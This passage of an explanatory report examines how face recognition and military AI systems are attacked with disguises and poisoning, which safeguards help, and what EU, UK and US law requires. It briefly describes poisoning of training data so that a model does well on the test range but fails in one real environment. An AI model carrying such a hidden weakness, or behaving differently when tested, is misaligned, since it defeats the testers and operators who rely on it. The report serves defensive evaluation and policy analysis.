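*P* is the share of its normal performance that the system keeps under attack. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing the attack, scaled from 0 to 1, and the θs are weights that add to 1. Suppose the weights on *P*, *T* and *C* are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If an attack cuts a vehicle's speed from 10 km/h to 4, *P* is 0.4. If *T* is 0.5 and *C* is 0.3, the weighted sum is 0.4 and *R* is 2.5. DARPA hopes to raise *R* by 40% during each exercise.

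Combining the three measures favors attacks that an enemy could afford, but it can hide how much damage they do. A quick, cheap attack with a *P* of 0.7 and a *T* and *C* of 0.1 also gives an *R* of 2.5, although the vehicle loses 30% of its speed instead of 60%. A commander deciding whether to use the vehicle needs to see *P* separately.

No results from either exercise seem to be public. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February, and Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May that includes field tests. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes four months of planning before the first exercise. If the schedule began with these contracts, that exercise should end in the first half of 2027. DARPA must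 approve any publication, so outsiders may learn little even then.

### What each safeguard can fix

Testing cannot find every weakness, so operators also need safeguards that limit what a successful deception can do.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An official watches the capture | Masks, held-up pictures, covered faces | The passport already contains a morph, or the official is careless or corrupt |
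| A second kind of sensor | Deception that affects one signal, such as printed colours | The attacker deceives both, or the operator has no rule for disagreements |
| Limits on tries | Attacks that work occasionally | The attacker has many identities, or succeeds first time |
| Independent evidence before action | False matches, accidental or deliberate | The system misses someone, so nobody looks for evidence |
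| Logging | Deception that comes to light later | The harm has already happened |
| Rapid retraining | A disguise that the operator knows about | Nobody has noticed the disguise |
| A fallback procedure | Continued reliance on a system that no longer deserves trust | Staff cannot cope with the extra work |

A police force could estimate how often people evade its face recognition system by putting volunteers on a test watchlist and sending them past the cameras in ordinary disguises. Alert logs can't show this because a missed face produces no alert. If the system detected the volunteers on 60 of 100 independent passes, the true detection rate for those disguises would probably be between 50% and 70%. The logs should record the software version, threshold and original image so that investigators can repeat a search when they learn of a new attack. Keeping the faces of everyone who passes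 would conflict with privacy, but the force can keep only the volunteers' footage.

Retraining can give an attacker a chance to corrupt the model. DARPA's call for proposals describes someone who alters stored training data so that a model performs badly in one environment but still does well on the test range. An operator rushing to train a model on a new disguise may check the training examples less carefully. Keeping the old version of the model, and testing the new one on both old and new attacks, makes it easier to spot the damage and undo it.

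A fallback needs a rule for when to use it and enough staff to run it. Suppose a border's automatic gates handle 3,000 travellers an hour and its officers can properly check only 600. If an attack shuts the gates, the officers must either let a long queue build up or spend a fifth of the usual time on each traveller. An attacker who can fool an overworked officer but not the gates might shut the gates down on purpose.

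### When layers fail together

If three checks each miss 10% of attackers and their errors are independent, one attacker in 1,000 gets past all three. If instead one attacker in 20 has a mask that fools every check, and each check misses about 5% of the others, each check still misses about 10% overall. But about one attacker in 20 now gets past all three, 50 times as many.

Checks tend to fail together when they rely on the same input, equipment or information. If someone swaps in a different face between the camera and the software, two recognisers that receive the same picture will both accept it. Adding a thermal camera does not help if its video passes through the same hacked computer as the ordinary camera's. Reviewers and witnesses who see the software's candidate before making their own judgement are not fully independent checks either.

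An agency can look for these links between layers by asking what an attacker would have to control to defeat two layers at once. It should also test the layers together, because multiplying their separate error rates gives the correct combined rate only if the layers fail independently, which is what the agency needs to check.

### Secrecy and disclosure

Security engineers usually assume that an attacker knows how a system works, a principle they trace to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. RAND's results support this assumption for image recognition, since keeping the model completely secret preserved little accuracy. But publishing a newly discovered weakness before anyone can fix it helps attackers immediately, including those who would not have found it themselves.

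But an agency that keeps a weakness secret leaves every other user of the product exposed. A common compromise in computer security is to tell the manufacturer privately and publish after a deadline. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the inventors of all 13 defences before submitting their paper. With face recognition, the agency should also tell other operators, because they can post an officer at the gate while they wait for an update, and software fixes may not stop some disguises.

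Operators can publish error rates for each broad type of attack without revealing the materials or patterns that worked. Attackers can use these rates to choose a type of attack, but they could probably guess already that a good mask works better than a photograph. The rates are more useful to courts and police buyers, who have no other way of knowing that a system misses 14% of masks. A defendant may need more, such as the image that police searched and the settings they used, and a judge can order disclosure of these details to the defence without making them public.

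### What the law requires

Few rules on face recognition expressly require it to resist deception. The clearest is Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which requires high-risk AI systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to change their output by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must address poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model err. The high-risk list includes remote biometric identification, such as watchlist cameras. It excludes systems that only verify a person's claimed identity, so an ordinary passport gate may be exempt.

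Article 15 does not yet apply to watchlist cameras. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as watchlist cameras, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A painted face is arguably an input designed to make the model err, but even after Article 15 applies, the Act won't specify how many painted faces a system must recognise.

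Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits police from using live remote biometric identification in public places except to find victims of certain crimes and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Police need a national law that permits the use and, except in emergencies, prior approval from a court or independent authority. They may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based only on the software's output. These conditions limit the damage from a false match, but they don't set a standard for how well the software must resist disguises.

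The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a police force and an army bought the same recogniser, Article 15 would therefore protect only the police. For autonomous weapons, the 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive 3000.09 requires tests showing that the weapons work as intended against enemies who adapt and use realistic countermeasures. DARPA has judged that the military has little ability to run such tests, which suggests that this rule is hard to carry out.

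British police use live face recognition under general policing powers, subject to human rights, equality and data protection law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. Data protection law also requires forces to keep personal data secure, which could cover a hacked video feed but is unlikely to cover a person wearing a mask. McConvey (2026), in *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement*, reported in October that new rules for immigration officers include watchlist safeguards and accuracy thresholds. An accuracy threshold limits ordinary errors, but a system can meet it without being tested against disguises.

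The United States has no general federal statute on police face recognition, so the rules depend on the state or city. Washington State's 2020 law and Maryland's 2024 law both forbid police to use a match as the only basis for probable cause, the level of suspicion needed for an arrest. Washington also requires agencies to let outsiders test the software for accuracy and for differences in performance between groups of people. Neither law requires the software to resist deliberate deception before police can use it. The federal ruling in Osorio's case also concerns what police may do with a match, not how easily someone could fake or prevent one.

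### Whether to deploy

One position is to prohibit recognition software wherever a mistake could kill or jail someone. Nobody can measure how a system will perform against a disguise that doesn't exist yet, and nobody can undo a death or six months in jail. A ban is also easier to enforce than a promise to use the software carefully.

Under a ban, people would still have to decide whom to stop or shoot at, and they are also bad at recognising strangers, as the tests on passport officers showed. Supporters of a ban can reply that different officers make different mistakes, while a disguise that defeats one copy of a program will probably defeat them all. An attacker can also test the disguise on a copy at home. This reply is strong for air strikes, where nobody can check the target's identity afterwards. It is much weaker for a search for a missing child, where a false match may lead only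 to a short conversation with a stranger.

A less restrictive position is that police may use the software to produce leads but not to justify action. This keeps most of its value to detectives, and a false match, whether accidental or deliberately caused, should then only create some extra work. It is hard to decide, however, what counts as independent evidence. Suppose a match has a 30% chance of being right, and police then find a phone record that is 20 times as likely if the suspect is guilty as if they are innocent. The chance of guilt rises to about 90%. If the new evidence is instead a witness picking the software's candidate from a line-up, which might be only twice as likely when the suspect is guilty, the chance rises to 46%.

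A rule that police may use the software's matches only as leads should therefore also bar them from building a line-up around its candidate. The rule is hard to apply to live cameras and automatic gates. A live camera alert is useful only if officers act within minutes, and stopping someone already goes beyond treating the match as a lead. So does opening a gate automatically. The rule also doesn't help when the software misses somebody.

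The most permissive of these positions allows the software to affect decisions directly if it has layered safeguards, because the alternatives also fail. On this view, a gate that stops more impostors than officers do makes the border safer even if a few masks fool it. London's live cameras produced ten false alerts among more than three million faces, which is also a reason to doubt that such cameras must lead to many mistaken stops.

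The comparison is only fair if the agency has tested both the software and its staff against the same determined attackers, which few agencies seem to have done. Safeguards can also weaken as managers cut the officers who watch the gates and reviewers get used to agreeing with the software. Supporters can answer these objections by making permission temporary, so that an agency would have to repeat the adaptive tests after every major update and stop using the system if it did worse than the alternative. That would be expensive, and an agency that cannot afford it has little basis for claiming that its safeguards work.
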